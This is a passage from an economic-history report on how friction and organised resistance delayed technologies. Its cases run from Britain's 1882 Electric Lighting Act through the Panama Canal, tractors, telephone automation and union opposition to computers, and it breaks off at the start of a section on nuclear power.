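Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act in August 1882, a few weeks before Thomas Edison opened his power station in Pearl Street, New York. Under the Act, a British company that wanted to lay cables under the streets needed permission from the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce. After 21 years the local council could force the company to sell for only the value of its plant at that date, with nothing for goodwill or future profits.

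Joseph Chamberlain, the minister who brought in the Act, had earlier taken Birmingham's gasworks into public ownership. He wanted to stop private companies from gaining the kind of permanent monopolies that many gas and water companies had. Councils that owned gasworks also had an interest in keeping out a competitor, although slowing electricity was not the stated aim.

Companies obtained dozens of permits in 1883 and let most of them lapse. They blamed the purchase clause, and a rough calculation shows why investors disliked it. Suppose that a company spends £100,000 on a power station, and that the council later takes it for £30,000. The company must recover the other £70,000 before then. If it sets aside an equal sum each year at 5% interest, it needs:

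| Years before purchase | Sum set aside each year | Share of original investment |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | £1,960 | 2.0% |
| 42 | £520 | 0.5% |

A cost of 2% a year mattered when safe government bonds paid about 3%. The clause was worse for later improvements, because a company that bought a new generator in its fifteenth year had only six years to earn the money back. In 1888, after years of complaints from the industry and with electric lighting spreading in America, Parliament extended the period to 42 years. Investment in power stations then picked up quickly, especially in London.

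The Act could explain this timing, but so could other changes at almost the same time. A speculative boom in British electrical shares had collapsed before the Act became law, so investors would have been wary in 1883 even without it. Early power stations used direct current at low voltage and could supply only customers nearby. By 1888 engineers had practical transformers, which let a station send alternating current much further, to many more customers. The revival might therefore have come in the late 1880s without any change in the law.

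Electric light also faced stronger competition from gas in Britain than in the United States. Coal was cheap, the gas companies were well established, and gas commonly cost at least twice as much in New York as in London. The purchase clause did not cause the failure of two early electricity supplies. Edison's company opened a station at Holborn Viaduct in London early in 1882, before the Act, but it lost money and closed in 1886. Godalming, a small town in Surrey that had a public electricity supply from 1881, went back to gas in 1884.

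The German case weakens British companies' complaints. Berlin's 1884 contract with its electricity company gave the city a share of the receipts and an option to buy the works, yet the company went ahead. Its terms were more generous than those of the British Act, and it had the centre of a fast-growing capital to supply. Public rights of purchase evidently did not stop investment when the rest of the bargain was attractive.

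The 1882 terms were in force for six years, the longest delay they could have caused directly. Cheap gas and immature technology probably account for at least half of that delay. Some companies also avoided the Act by running wires overhead, as the Grosvenor Gallery station in London did from 1885.

British electricity supply lagged behind that of the United States and Germany well after 1888, partly because Parliament had divided the market into small areas. Permits usually covered a single local authority's area, and many councils set up their own small power stations and defended them against larger companies. Just before the First World War, London still had more than sixty suppliers, using many different voltages and frequencies. Parliament did not create a body to build a national grid until 1926. As incumbents, the councils resisted mergers to protect their own works, but most of them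 wanted to sell more electricity.

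## Delays with no organised opponent: disease, old plant and cheap labour

The Electric Lighting Acts were only one of several causes of Britain's slow start with electric light. Many other technologies arrived late or spread slowly although hardly anyone organised against them. In some cases, disease killed the people building and running the machines. In others, owners of sound old factories had little reason to buy new equipment, or low wages made labour-saving machines poor value.

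### Disease and the Panama Canal

A French company led by Ferdinand de Lesseps began work on a canal across Panama in 1881 and expected to finish in about eight years. It ran out of money and stopped work in 1889. The United States took over in 1904, and the canal opened in 1914, 25 years later than the French had planned. Much of the digging relied on steam-powered excavators, dredgers and trains, so although a canal is not a general-purpose technology, the delay gives some idea of how badly disease could disrupt steam-powered work.

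The death tolls below come from The Star's *A century of hard work on the Panama Canal* (2014). The French workforce figure is from the Panama Canal Authority's *The French Canal Construction*, and the American one is from Chaves-Carballo's work on the canal's medical history.

| | French works, 1881–1889 | American works, 1904–1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | about 22,000 | about 5,600 |
| Peak workforce | about 19,000 | over 50,000 |
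| Deaths per year | 2,750 | 560 |
| Deaths per year as a share of peak workforce | 14% | 1% |

The French total is an estimate, because sick workers avoided the hospitals and many deaths were never recorded. The causes of death are also uncertain. A history of malaria in Provence, *Analysis of the causes of spawning of large-scale, severe malarial epidemics*, gives estimates that 20–28% of the French company's workforce died, but only about 4% clearly from yellow fever or malaria. Doctors probably missed many of the malaria deaths.

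Nobody had yet shown that mosquitoes carried yellow fever or malaria. Hospital staff stood the bed legs in pans of water to keep insects off the patients, and gardeners dug water channels around the flower beds to stop ants. Mosquitoes bred in the pans and channels, and patients admitted for other complaints caught one of the two diseases on the ward.

The Americans did no better at first. Yellow fever broke out in late 1904, and nearly three-quarters of the American workers had fled by January 1905. By then scientists knew how the diseases spread, and William Gorgas, the army doctor in charge of sanitation, had already cleared yellow fever from Havana. President Roosevelt backed him against his sceptical superiors. Gorgas sent out 4,000 people to fumigate houses, fit screens and remove standing water, and by the end of 1905 the yellow fever deaths had stopped, according to the Linda Hall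 Library's *Panama Canal*.

Malaria was harder to control. Work crews drained pools within 200 yards of every village, cut the grass to less than a foot high and poured oil on water they could not drain. About half the workforce took quinine each day, and collectors went from house to house catching mosquitoes. The CDC's *The Panama Canal* reports that the malaria death rate among employees fell from 11.59 per 1,000 in November 1906 to 1.23 in December 1909. Hospital admissions for malaria fell from 82 per 100 workers in 1906 to 8 in 1913, according to Hurtado, Cumbrera and colleagues (2020), *Long-term transmission patterns and public health policies leading to malaria elimination*. In 1906 the death rate from all causes was 59 per 1,000 among non-white employees and 17 per 1,000 among white employees.

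The Panama Canal Authority blames the French failure mainly on de Lesseps's insistence on a canal at sea level. That meant cutting down through the mountains, and the deeper the French dug, the more earth slid back into the cut. Their machines were too light, and they dumped the spoil too close to the edge. By July 1885 they had removed about a tenth of the earth they needed to. A French engineer, Godin de Lépinay, had proposed a canal with locks in 1879 and estimated that it would take six years, but the company did not accept locks until 1887. Disease was also an obstacle, and Gorgas thought the Americans would have done no better than the French without knowing about mosquitoes, according to Popular Science's *Lessons From The Panama Canal, 100 Years Ago*.

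The pace of the digging supports the Canal Authority's view. At Culebra, the highest point of the route, the French lowered the ground by 3 feet in 1886, 10 in 1887 and 20 in 1888. They still didn't know that mosquitoes spread disease, so better organisation must explain most of the improvement. An American company had also finished a railway across the same isthmus in the 1850s, building about 72 km in five years despite a terrible number of deaths.

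Disease slowed the French. Work sometimes stopped because there were too few healthy men, and the company went through six directors in about three years, partly because of yellow fever. Each lost month cost money, and investors stopped lending before the new plan could work. The collapse wiped out the holdings of 800,000 French investors (ENR's *From the Archives*), and the successor company could not raise enough to finish. Most of the delay between 1889 and 1904 was therefore financial, though disease had contributed to it. A company that chose locks in 1879 might well have finished in the 1890s, with thousands more deaths. Disease probably delayed the canal by some years directly, but it can't account for all 25 years.

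### Steam transport in tropical Africa

Steamboats could travel up African rivers well before most European crews could survive the trip. In *The Tools of Empire*, Daniel Headrick (1981) gives quinine a central role in overcoming this delay. In 1832 the Scottish merchant Macgregor Laird took two steamers up the Niger, and 39 of the 48 Europeans on board died, mostly of fever. In 1854 William Baikie took another steamer up the river, gave the Europeans quinine every day as a preventive, and brought all of them back alive.

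Those 22 years are a reasonable estimate of how long malaria kept steamers out of regular use on the Niger, which would make the delay durable. Chemists had isolated quinine in 1820, so the main remaining obstacle was that people didn't routinely take enough of it before falling ill.

Disease did less to stop railways. Rapids block the lower Congo, and porters had to carry everything around them, including steamers in pieces. Between 1890 and 1898 a Belgian company built a railway past the rapids, less than 400 km long, from Matadi to Léopoldville (now Kinshasa). The official death toll was 1,932, of whom 132 were white, and the true number was probably higher. The builders spent much of the eight years on the first few kilometres, where the track had to climb out of a gorge, so terrain may have delayed them as much as illness did. A colonial company willing to let workers die could build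 a railway through a malarial region, just as the American company had in Panama.

Economists have measured the burden of disease more systematically, though not its effect on steam engines or factories. In *The Effect of the TseTse Fly on African Development* (2015), Marcella Alsan built an index of how well the climate in each part of Africa suits the tsetse fly, which spreads a disease fatal to many cattle and horses. Ethnic groups in places that suited the fly were less likely to keep large animals, use ploughs or have centralised states before colonial rule. A similar climate was not associated with these differences outside Africa, where there are no tsetse flies. This is good evidence that an animal disease held back farming technology for centuries. The implications for railways are less clear, because a region where oxen can't pull carts has more to gain from a train.

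In *Disease and Development* (2007), Hoyt Bleakley studied a campaign against hookworm, an intestinal parasite, in the American South from about 1910. Around 40% of the region's school-age children had it. School attendance and literacy rose more in the areas that had been worst infected, and children who grew up after the campaign later earned more. Healthier and better-educated workers may well have made new machines more profitable, but Bleakley did not measure the use of machinery.

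### Factories built for steam

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in the United States in 1883. The table gives their share of the power capacity used to drive machines, calculated from figures in Devine, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
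| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |
| 1939 | 86% |

Electric motors took about 35 years to reach half of the total. At first they cost more than steam in big factories. A small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, but a large one could burn as little as 1.5. Electricity from a central station could therefore undercut a printer's small engine years before it could compete with the engine of a large mill.

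The layout of factories was a longer-lasting obstacle. A steam engine turned a long shaft that ran under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath it. The shaft and belts turned all day even if only one machine was in use. The first factories to electrify usually replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. Later ones gave each group of machines a shorter shaft and its own motor. Managers could arrange the floor to suit the work only when every machine had its own motor, and doing so required a different factory design. Some older plants kept their long shafts until the 1960s.

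The economic historian Paul David made this history famous by using it to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s. His *Computer and Dynamo* drew an explicit parallel between the two technologies. He argued in part that owners had no reason to scrap factories that still worked.

Suppose an old steam factory makes goods for $10 each in wages, fuel and materials, and its owner has already paid off the building. A new electric factory would cut the running cost to $8 but add $3 per item for the building and equipment. The owner keeps the old factory because $10 is less than $11. A manufacturer who needs a new building anyway chooses electricity, because a new steam factory would cost $13 per item. If factories last forty years and owners replace them at an even pace, half will still use steam twenty years after electricity became the better choice for new factories.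 That is long enough to count as a durable delay, even though nobody tried to stop electricity.

The benefits also came late. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% afterwards. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration to the new electric factory. Devine agrees that electricity mattered but notes that large, professionally managed companies were spreading at the same time.

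The spread of motors also slowed partway through. A logistic curve drawn through the 1899 and 1909 figures reaches 90% around 1927, but the actual share was only 78% in 1929. Someone who saw only these figures might suspect that opponents had begun obstructing new installations.

### Horses, tractors and wages

American farmers began to buy tractors around 1910, yet they still had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. The slow switch seemed irrational to many economists. Adjusted for inflation, tractors cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, so farmers apparently should have been just as eager to buy them. One study calculated that in 1929, for every corn belt farmer who had a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't.

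In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri argue that most of these farmers were right to wait. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so a tractor's value depended on wages. Real farm wages hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Tractors also improved, so the same money bought a more useful machine.

Expected improvements can themselves make waiting sensible. The cost of using a machine for one year, apart from fuel and repairs, is its price today minus the present value of what it will sell for next year:

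q = p − (1 − d)p′ / (1 + i)

Here p is the price today, p′ is next year's price for a new machine of the same quality, d is the share of the machine that wears out in a year, and i is the interest rate. Take a $1,000 tractor with d at 10% and i at 5%. If prices stay the same, a year's use costs about $143. If better designs will cut the price of an equally good tractor by 10% next year, a year's use costs about $229, or 60% more, because the farmer's tractor will lose value to newer models.

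Manuelli and Seshadri put actual prices, wages and interest rates into a model in which farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year. The model reproduces the S-shaped rise of the tractor closely and the decline of the horse fairly well. It includes no opponents and no shortage of credit or information. They call this "frictionless" because economists use "friction" to mean a departure from perfect markets. This report uses the word more broadly, and in that sense the friction was low wages and immature machines.

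The model's good fit is only limited evidence. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated some of its parameters from data, which helps it to match, and they assumed that farmers could rent any machine they wanted, though some surely struggled to borrow. Still, the result shows that a fifty-year transition can be explained without such obstacles, and without resistance by interest groups, which other economists had proposed as a general reason for slow adoption.

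### Ninety years to automate the telephone

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889 that let callers dial a number without an operator. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, and it converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

AT&T was large and rich, made its own equipment and employed scientists who had studied the switch for years. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain the first thirty years of delay partly by how much else depended on operators. Operators timed calls for billing, helped confused customers and dealt with emergencies. Callers in big cities asked for exchanges by name, which they could not dial until AT&T added letters to the dial. The company also needed new telephones, directories, buildings and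 accounts. Early trials of its own equipment saved little money and did not improve service.

The size of towns explains much of the next sixty years. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is already more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises with this number. If a switch saves s per possible connection and costs F to install, it pays roughly when

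sQ² / 2 > F, or Q > √(2F / s)

A city with ten times as many subscribers would save a hundred times as much by converting to dial. Halving the price of the equipment would lower the minimum size at which a town was worth converting by only about 30%. These figures overstate the difficulty for small towns, since a small exchange needs less equipment than a large one, but the order in which cities converted fits the theory. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those below the top 500.

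According to the Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks, AT&T's managers preferred human operators because they thought operators gave better service, and they never replied when Strowger offered to sell them his switch. But declining to buy the switch is different from resisting its use by others, and several independent telephone companies installed it.

The telephone operators came closer to being organised opponents. Newspapers reported the job losses, and union representatives confronted AT&T's executives at congressional hearings around 1940. But about 60% of AT&T's system had already switched to dialling by then, so the protests came too late to explain the first thirty years of delay. The big cities also converted first, even though the most operators stood to lose their jobs there. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to replace its manual exchanges with automatic ones,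 and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. Both had state-run telephone services, so AT&T's private monopoly is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay.

### Why slow spread is weak evidence of resistance

These waits are mostly longer than the better-supported delays from resistance.

| Case | Period measured | Years |
|---|---|---|
| **Little or no organised opposition** | | |
| Electric motors in American factories | First use to half of drive power | about 35 |
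| Tractors on American farms | First sales to near-disappearance of horses | about 50 |
| Automatic switching at AT&T | Invention to first installation | 30 |
| **Organised opposition** | | |
| Shearing machines in Trowbridge | Estimated delay | about 13 |
| Railways in the Papal States | Estimated delay | about 10 |
| Cars in Britain | Estimated delay | 5–8 |
| Railways in China | Estimated delay | about 20 |

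The first three figures in the table are whole waits, including the time that any technology needs to improve and spread, while the last four are estimates of only the extra time that opponents added. So the table doesn't prove that friction is three times as powerful as resistance. It does mean that a historian who found a thirty-year wait and some angry workers could easily attribute to the workers years of delay that would have happened anyway.

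Slow spread is too common to be good evidence of its cause. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a survey of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Steam locomotives took 54 years. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of technologies with effective opponents spread slowly, and that half of the others do too. A historian who began by thinking there was a 20% chance that opponents had delayed a machine should raise that to only 31% on learning that it spread slowly. The estimate will move little whenever slow spread is common without opponents.

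Better evidence comes from first ruling out the ordinary causes, as the tractor study did with wages and prices, and then checking whether any delay remains. Nobody has the data to do this for most of the older cases of resistance, so historians instead have to compare similar places or look for a sudden change when a ban ends.

Friction also limits how much delay a ban can cause. Suppose that a technology becomes worth adopting in year F, and that opponents keep it out until year B. Adoption begins in whichever year is later, so the delay due to resistance is:

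delay = max(0, B − F)

Britain's strict rules for road locomotives lasted 31 years but delayed cars by only five to eight years, because hardly any cars were for sale for most of that time.

The formula treats F as fixed, which it often isn't. The farmers who bought clumsy tractors in the 1910s gave manufacturers money and experience to build better ones. If opponents had won a ban that kept those first machines off most American farms, F would have come later, and the ban could have caused a longer delay than its dates suggest. A ban in one county would have made little difference, because manufacturers could have kept selling and improving tractors elsewhere.

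## Unions against computers and automation since 1950

By the middle of the twentieth century, unions in many countries had legal bargaining rights that the Luddites lacked, and could keep a machine out of a workplace by refusing to sign a contract instead of breaking it. Computing is the clearest case of a general-purpose technology that they opposed in this way. Clerks, printers and dockworkers all won limits on its use, mostly in workplaces whose customers could not easily go elsewhere. The unions often accepted computers eventually in exchange for compensation, and they do not seem to have slowed the development of computers. The longest delay in adoption was probably in India.

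### The insurance computer in Calcutta

India's government nationalised life insurance in 1956 and created a single employer, the Life Insurance Corporation (LIC). In 1964 LIC decided to replace its punched-card machines with computers. It installed one in Bombay in November 1965 and ordered another for Calcutta. The All-India Insurance Employees' Association called a one-day strike against the computers for 25 November 1966.

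The finance minister, Sachindra Chaudhuri, defended the computers in parliament the day before, in a debate printed as the Lok Sabha's *Proposed Strike by LIC Employees on 25th November, 1966* (1966). He said the switch would remove 383 jobs and create 225 over three years, a net loss of 158, while LIC was creating about 1,500 new jobs every year. He promised that nobody would be dismissed or lose pay. LIC had invited the union to talks five times, but the union would come only if scrapping the computers was on the agenda. Ranen Sen, a member from Calcutta, said employees distrusted the promise because the oil company Caltex had made a similar one, and within two or three years a large number of its staff were surplus.

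Chaudhuri's figures suggest that saving labour was a poor reason to get the machines. In the 1970s IBM leased its most popular computer in India for 850,000 rupees a year, according to Scroll.in. The wages saved would have covered the lease on two computers only if each of the 158 jobs cost LIC about 10,800 rupees a year, well above an ordinary clerk's pay. LIC mainly argued that it needed the computers to give policyholders decent service.

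On 31 March 1967 the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, rejected a resolution to ban automation. The union still won in Calcutta, where LIC never put its computer to use, though accounts differ on why. *Thinking Together* (2003), an article in People's Democracy, the weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), credits the union with preventing LIC from installing the computer. In Business Standard's *40 years ago...And now*, a former LIC official recalled that the computer reached Calcutta but the state's Communist government would not let LIC use it.

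LIC had expected to install the Calcutta computer in 1967, but its computerisation gathered pace only in the 1980s. The local delay was at least thirteen years and possibly more than twenty, which would make it durable. Bombay, where LIC was also the employer, is a good comparison for the first machine but a poor one for what would have followed, because LIC made slow progress there too.

### Indian banks

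By 1969, protests against computers were common enough that the Indian government appointed a committee, later led by the economist V. M. Dandekar. The committee expected computers to have little effect on jobs. Its 1972 report still recommended that employers get labour's formal agreement before introducing computers, according to Founding Fuel's *As debate rages over AI displacing jobs, history offers some insights*. The government followed this advice partly to please the unions. Scroll.in reports that officials also wanted to curb IBM, which dominated the Indian market and left the country in 1978.

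Bank employees already had a veto of this kind. A national settlement of 1966 allowed banks to use machines to post ledger entries, but only with a specific agreement for each function. The unions "all along resisted mechanisation", according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Mechanisation in Banking Industry* (1984). Indian organisations installed about 100 computers between 1967 and 1971, but banks received only two. That difference is the best evidence that resistance mattered, because the other buyers faced the same import controls and IBM prices. Banks could still send some work to outside firms. Tata Consultancy Services, then a small firm with two leased IBM machines, matched payments between branches for the Central Bank of India.

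The deadlock began to break in 1981, when a tribunal let the Reserve Bank, India's central bank, use computers as long as they displaced no more than a tenth of its staff. In September 1983 the commercial banks reached their own agreement with the unions, which allowed computers for listed purposes and ruled out dismissals. Many union members remained hostile, and the unions declared 1984 an "anti-computerisation" year. The officials planning the change were careful to call it "mechanisation", and the machines for bank branches were called "Advanced Ledger Posting Machines".

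A second agreement, in March 1987, capped the number of these machines. The figures come from the Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Computerisation in Banks* (1989).

| | Ledger-posting machines |
|---|---|
| Planned in 1984 for the end of 1989 | 30,000 |
| Maximum under the 1987 agreement, to September 1989 | 5,700 |
| Installed by 30 September 1989 | 4,776 |
| In live use by then | 3,409 |

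The cap was 81% below the original plan, but the banks did not reach even the cap. Crowded branches had no room for the machines, some cities had chronic power shortages, and suppliers had to rewrite software for each bank. A higher cap would therefore have made little difference by 1989.

The rules on what a machine could do probably limited the banks more. Each machine had to be unconnected to others and handle one kind of work, such as savings accounts, with no more than 256 kilobytes of memory. Rural and semi-urban branches could not have one. A bank that followed these rules could speed up its bookkeeping, but it could not let a customer of one branch withdraw money at another.

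Bank managers were not always eager either. Sujata Gothoskar's *Computerization and women's employment in India's banking sector*, which draws on 1992 interviews with employees, unionists and managers, quotes employees who said management "just dumped these machines here". A senior executive admitted that Indian banks, long protected from competition, had not been serious about computers. Both national agreements let any bank negotiate wider use with its own union, and foreign banks in India quickly did so and had computerised almost completely by 1992. Their task was easier because they had far fewer branches than the state banks and richer customers, but they show that a determined management could get past the national limits.

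The limits loosened for several reasons. In 1986 the railways began to sell tickets by computer. Passengers no longer had to take a day off work to book a seat, which considerably improved the public's opinion of computers. The 1987 agreement gave machine operators an extra 350 rupees a month, and by then the first machines had come in without job losses. The unions signed a much more permissive agreement in 1993. Soon afterwards the government's economic reforms allowed new private banks, such as HDFC Bank and ICICI Bank, which ran on linked computers from the start and had no old agreements to renegotiate.

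Brazil is a rough comparison for India, since it was also short of foreign currency and restricted computer imports. Bradesco, one of its largest banks, bought a computer in 1962, and the big Brazilian banks were linking their branches by the early 1980s. India's state banks mostly did so from the late 1990s, fifteen to twenty years later. But Brazil was richer, and its high inflation made slow payment processing very expensive. Indian banks also needed telephone lines, and Sharma (2015), in *Nehru and the Computer Revolution*, recalls waits of up to five years for one.

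Resistance probably delayed computers in the back offices of Indian banks by ten to fifteen years, compared with other large Indian employers. It added less to the delay in linking branches, which poor telephone service would have slowed anyway. Neither estimate reaches the twenty years needed to count as a durable delay, though the first comes close.

The delay was also limited to offices where the unions were strong. Indian scientists had put a computer of their own design into service in 1960, and the new engineering institutes kept training programmers throughout the dispute. Many of their graduates emigrated because they lacked work at home, and bank jobs might have kept some of them in India. But the Indian software industry, working largely for foreign clients, grew from $100 million to $100 billion in annual revenue in about 25 years. Tata Consultancy Services had fewer than 300 employees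 in 1969–70 and about 378,000 in 2016.

### Newspaper printers in New York

Newspaper printers were better placed than most workers to resist a machine, because a strike hurts publishers at once when a day-old paper has little value. Until the 1960s, printers set type on Linotypes, large keyboard machines that cast each line in hot metal. New York's printers belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union ("Big Six"), led by Bertram Powers. A strike that began in 1962 closed the city's papers for 114 days.

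In 1965 the *New York Post* installed an IBM computer that prepared copy for typesetting at more than 2,000 lines an hour. TIME's *Newspapers* reports that this was, in theory, ten times as fast as a skilled Linotype operator. The printers refused to work with the computer, and the same article called their union "medieval-minded". TIME's *Unions* reports that Powers wanted half of the savings in wages, and that the *Post*'s owner, Dorothy Schiff, removed the computer rather than pay.

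A demand like this can delay a machine even if the union has nothing against it. Let W be the wages that a computer saves each year, C its annual cost, and k the union's share of the savings. The publisher gains only if

(1 − k)W > C, or W > C / (1 − k)

If the union takes half the savings (k = ½), the computer must save at least twice what it costs. If a computer would only just pay for itself without the union's share, and computers get 15% cheaper every year, the cost will take ln 2 / −ln 0.85, or a little over four years, to halve and make the purchase worthwhile. The *Post* was losing money, so it may have been unable to pay even if the savings would have covered both the computer and the union's share.

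Powers' position weakened as the equipment improved. In September 1973 he disguised himself as an apprentice and slipped into a trade show to look at the latest photocomposing machines, which set type on film instead of in metal. A salesman told him that they would make unionised printers irrelevant. History of Information recounts that when the printers struck the *Daily News* in May 1974, the paper was able to print two million copies a day without them.

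Powers settled two months later. The publishers could automate as they liked, and in return they effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 printers and regular substitutes, 810 of them at the *New York Times*, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The printers approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41 (TIME's *The Press* describes them voting with white and black marbles). It is a little surprising that Powers got so much after losing his strongest leverage, but a strike could still have been expensive, and the publishers knew that the guaranteed jobs would disappear as the printers retired.

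The *Times* set its last issue by Linotype on 2 July 1978, thirteen years after the *Post* gave up its computer. The union had agreed to the change four years earlier, so its resistance explains at most nine years of the delay. It probably explains closer to five, because photocomposition was not ready for a paper of that size in 1965.

### London and the move to Wapping

The print unions in London held out longer. They controlled hiring at the national newspapers, and only their members could set type, so a journalist could not type a story straight into a computer. Times Newspapers stopped publishing for almost a year in 1978 and 1979 to force through new technology and lower staffing, but won very little of what it wanted. The unions were weaker outside London, and journalists at the *Nottingham Evening Post* were typing directly into a computer system by the late 1970s.

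Rupert Murdoch's News International broke the unions' hold in January 1986. The company had secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London and recruited members of the electricians' union to run it. When about 5,500 print workers went on strike, it dismissed them and moved its four papers there over a weekend. Recent laws had made it illegal for other unions to strike in sympathy, and courts seized the funds of the largest print union when it tried to stop distribution. Thousands of police kept the gates open for lorries. The strike ended in February 1987, and the other national papers adopted similar equipment within a few years.

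Fleet Street, as the national press was known, adopted the technology about eight years after New York and perhaps ten after Nottingham. It lagged behind New York partly because its employers had more bargains to strike. In New York, Powers could sell the consent of nearly all the printers who mattered in one vote. In London, each newspaper had to deal with many separate workplace branches, called chapels, and any of them could stop that night's edition. News International eventually paid compensation, but by then the recipients no longer had the power to refuse the change.

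### Dockworkers on two coasts

Ports are sheltered too, since a shipping company cannot move a harbour. On the Pacific coast of the United States, the longshoremen's union under Harry Bridges decided early that machines were coming and that it should seek payment for accepting them. In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the union gave up rules that required extra men and repeated handling of cargo. In return, employers promised not to lay off registered dockworkers and agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings.

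Containers, the standard steel boxes that cranes lift straight from ship to lorry, had come into use on the coast only two years earlier. Resistance there can hardly have delayed them by more than a few years. Despite the payments, dockworkers struck for more than four months in 1971 and 1972, partly over who should pack and unpack the containers.

The union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association, has taken a harder line on the computer-controlled cranes and vehicles that came later. About 45,000 of its members went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a pay rise of 62% over six years. The union and employers did not reach a deal on automation until January 2025. The contract that members ratified in February bars fully automated equipment, as did the previous one, signed in 2018. Employers may introduce partly automated cranes and other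 new technology, but they must protect jobs and in some cases add them. Employers accepted these limits even though they also granted the large pay rise, whereas in 1960 they had paid for the right to use machines. The limits are still in force in 2026, and the contract runs until the end of September 2030.

Rotterdam has had an automated container terminal since 1993, but the limits may not explain the delay of more than thirty years since then. Most terminals elsewhere aren't automated either, including many whose workers have no power to object. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. The consultancy McKinsey found in 2018 that automation had cut operating costs by 15–35% but also reduced productivity by 7–15%.

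Comparisons between ports are generally weak evidence of automation's effects, because owners tend to automate where wages are high or land is scarce. Los Angeles and Long Beach, which have America's most automated terminals, came at the bottom of a World Bank ranking of 370 ports for 2021. But the ranking measured how long ships spent in port during the pandemic, when both harbours were badly congested, so it reveals little about automation. If full automation is not yet profitable at most ports, the East Coast ban has so far delayed very little. The ban will delay more if the machines improve before 2030 and the union renews it.

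### Where incumbents can slow a technology

These cases all come from industries where a dispute made news, so they may exaggerate how often resistance works. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2009) looked for the effects of resistance more systematically, using data on 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries.

Their design rests on a simple observation. Some technologies replace a close predecessor, whose owners and workers have a reason to lobby against the newcomer. Others have no such rival, so nobody in particular wants to stop them. Countries also differ in how costly their institutions make it to erect barriers. If lobbies matter, institutions should make more difference to the first kind of technology. In simplified form:

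A = a + bI + cP + d(I × P)

A is how far a technology has spread in a country, I is higher where institutions make barriers harder to erect, and P is 1 if the technology has a close predecessor and 0 otherwise. The term b is the effect good institutions have on every technology, for instance by making the country richer. The term d is their extra effect on technologies with a close predecessor, which indicates lobbying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better institutions raise the use of a technology by 5 percentage points if it has no predecessor and by 12 points if it has one. Comin and Hobijn would attribute the 7-point difference to lobbies.

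Comin and Hobijn found a significantly larger effect for technologies with a predecessor, whichever of the relevant institutions they looked at, and they call these effects "quantitatively important". Their design improves on comparing rich countries with poor ones, but its weakness is that a technology with a predecessor also has to displace old equipment that still works, as electric motors did in American factories. If bad institutions make it harder to borrow, they could slow that kind of replacement more than others, even without lobbying. The result also covers firms and officials, not only unions, and it measures differences in spread, which do not convert directly into years of delay.

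The union cases fit the same conditions fairly well. Photocomposition replaced the Linotype in the same room, and the Linotype operators had a union and the means to stop the paper. Bank clerks in India had a national agreement that required their consent to computerisation. American telephone operators, by contrast, confronted their employer only after most of the system had switched to dialling. When customers could easily switch to a competitor, as they could once private banks opened in India, a union that kept computers out also put its members' jobs at risk.

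The conditions also help to explain why computers kept improving. Printers and bank clerks had no say in the companies and laboratories that designed computers, and those companies had other customers. India was far too small a market for a boycott by its banks to have affected IBM's research. To slow the development of computers, unions would have had to win inside the firms that made them, or keep computers out of most of the world's offices at the same time.

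## Nuclear power since the 1970s

Nuclear power is the most commonly cited example of a protest movement durably slowing a major technology, rather than keeping it out of a few workplaces. Utilities in many countries ordered nuclear plants eagerly until the mid-1970s, and then most of them stopped. Lawsuits, protests and safety rules multiplied in those years. But growth in electricity demand also fell by more than half and borrowing became very expensive, so energy economists still disagree about why the orders stopped.

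### From forecasts to cancellations

World nuclear capacity grew from 7 gigawatts (GW) in 1965 to about 92 GW in 1975. That year, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expected close to 250 GW by 1980, but capacity in 1980 was about 135 GW. It passed 250 GW around 1986, roughly six years later than the IAEA had expected.

The United States fell much further short of its plans. In 1974 President Nixon's administration was planning for 1,000 nuclear plants, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The bumpy road to nuclear energy*. An antinuclear group counted 253 reactors ordered, of which utilities cancelled 71 before construction and abandoned another 50 half-built. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports that annual orders peaked at 41 in 1973, fell to two in 1978 and stopped in 1979. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered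 after 1973.

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity kept rising for years because reactors ordered before the slump were still opening. The figures before 2025 are approximate.

| Year | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 2% |
| 1980 | 8% |
| 1990 | 17% |
| 2000 | 17% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2020 | 10% |
| 2025 | 9% |

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at 17.5% in 1996. Reactors generated more electricity in 2025 than in any earlier year, but total supply has grown faster since 1996, as the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* explains.

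Countries had very different experiences. The costs below exclude interest and inflation.

| | Early construction times | Later construction times | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
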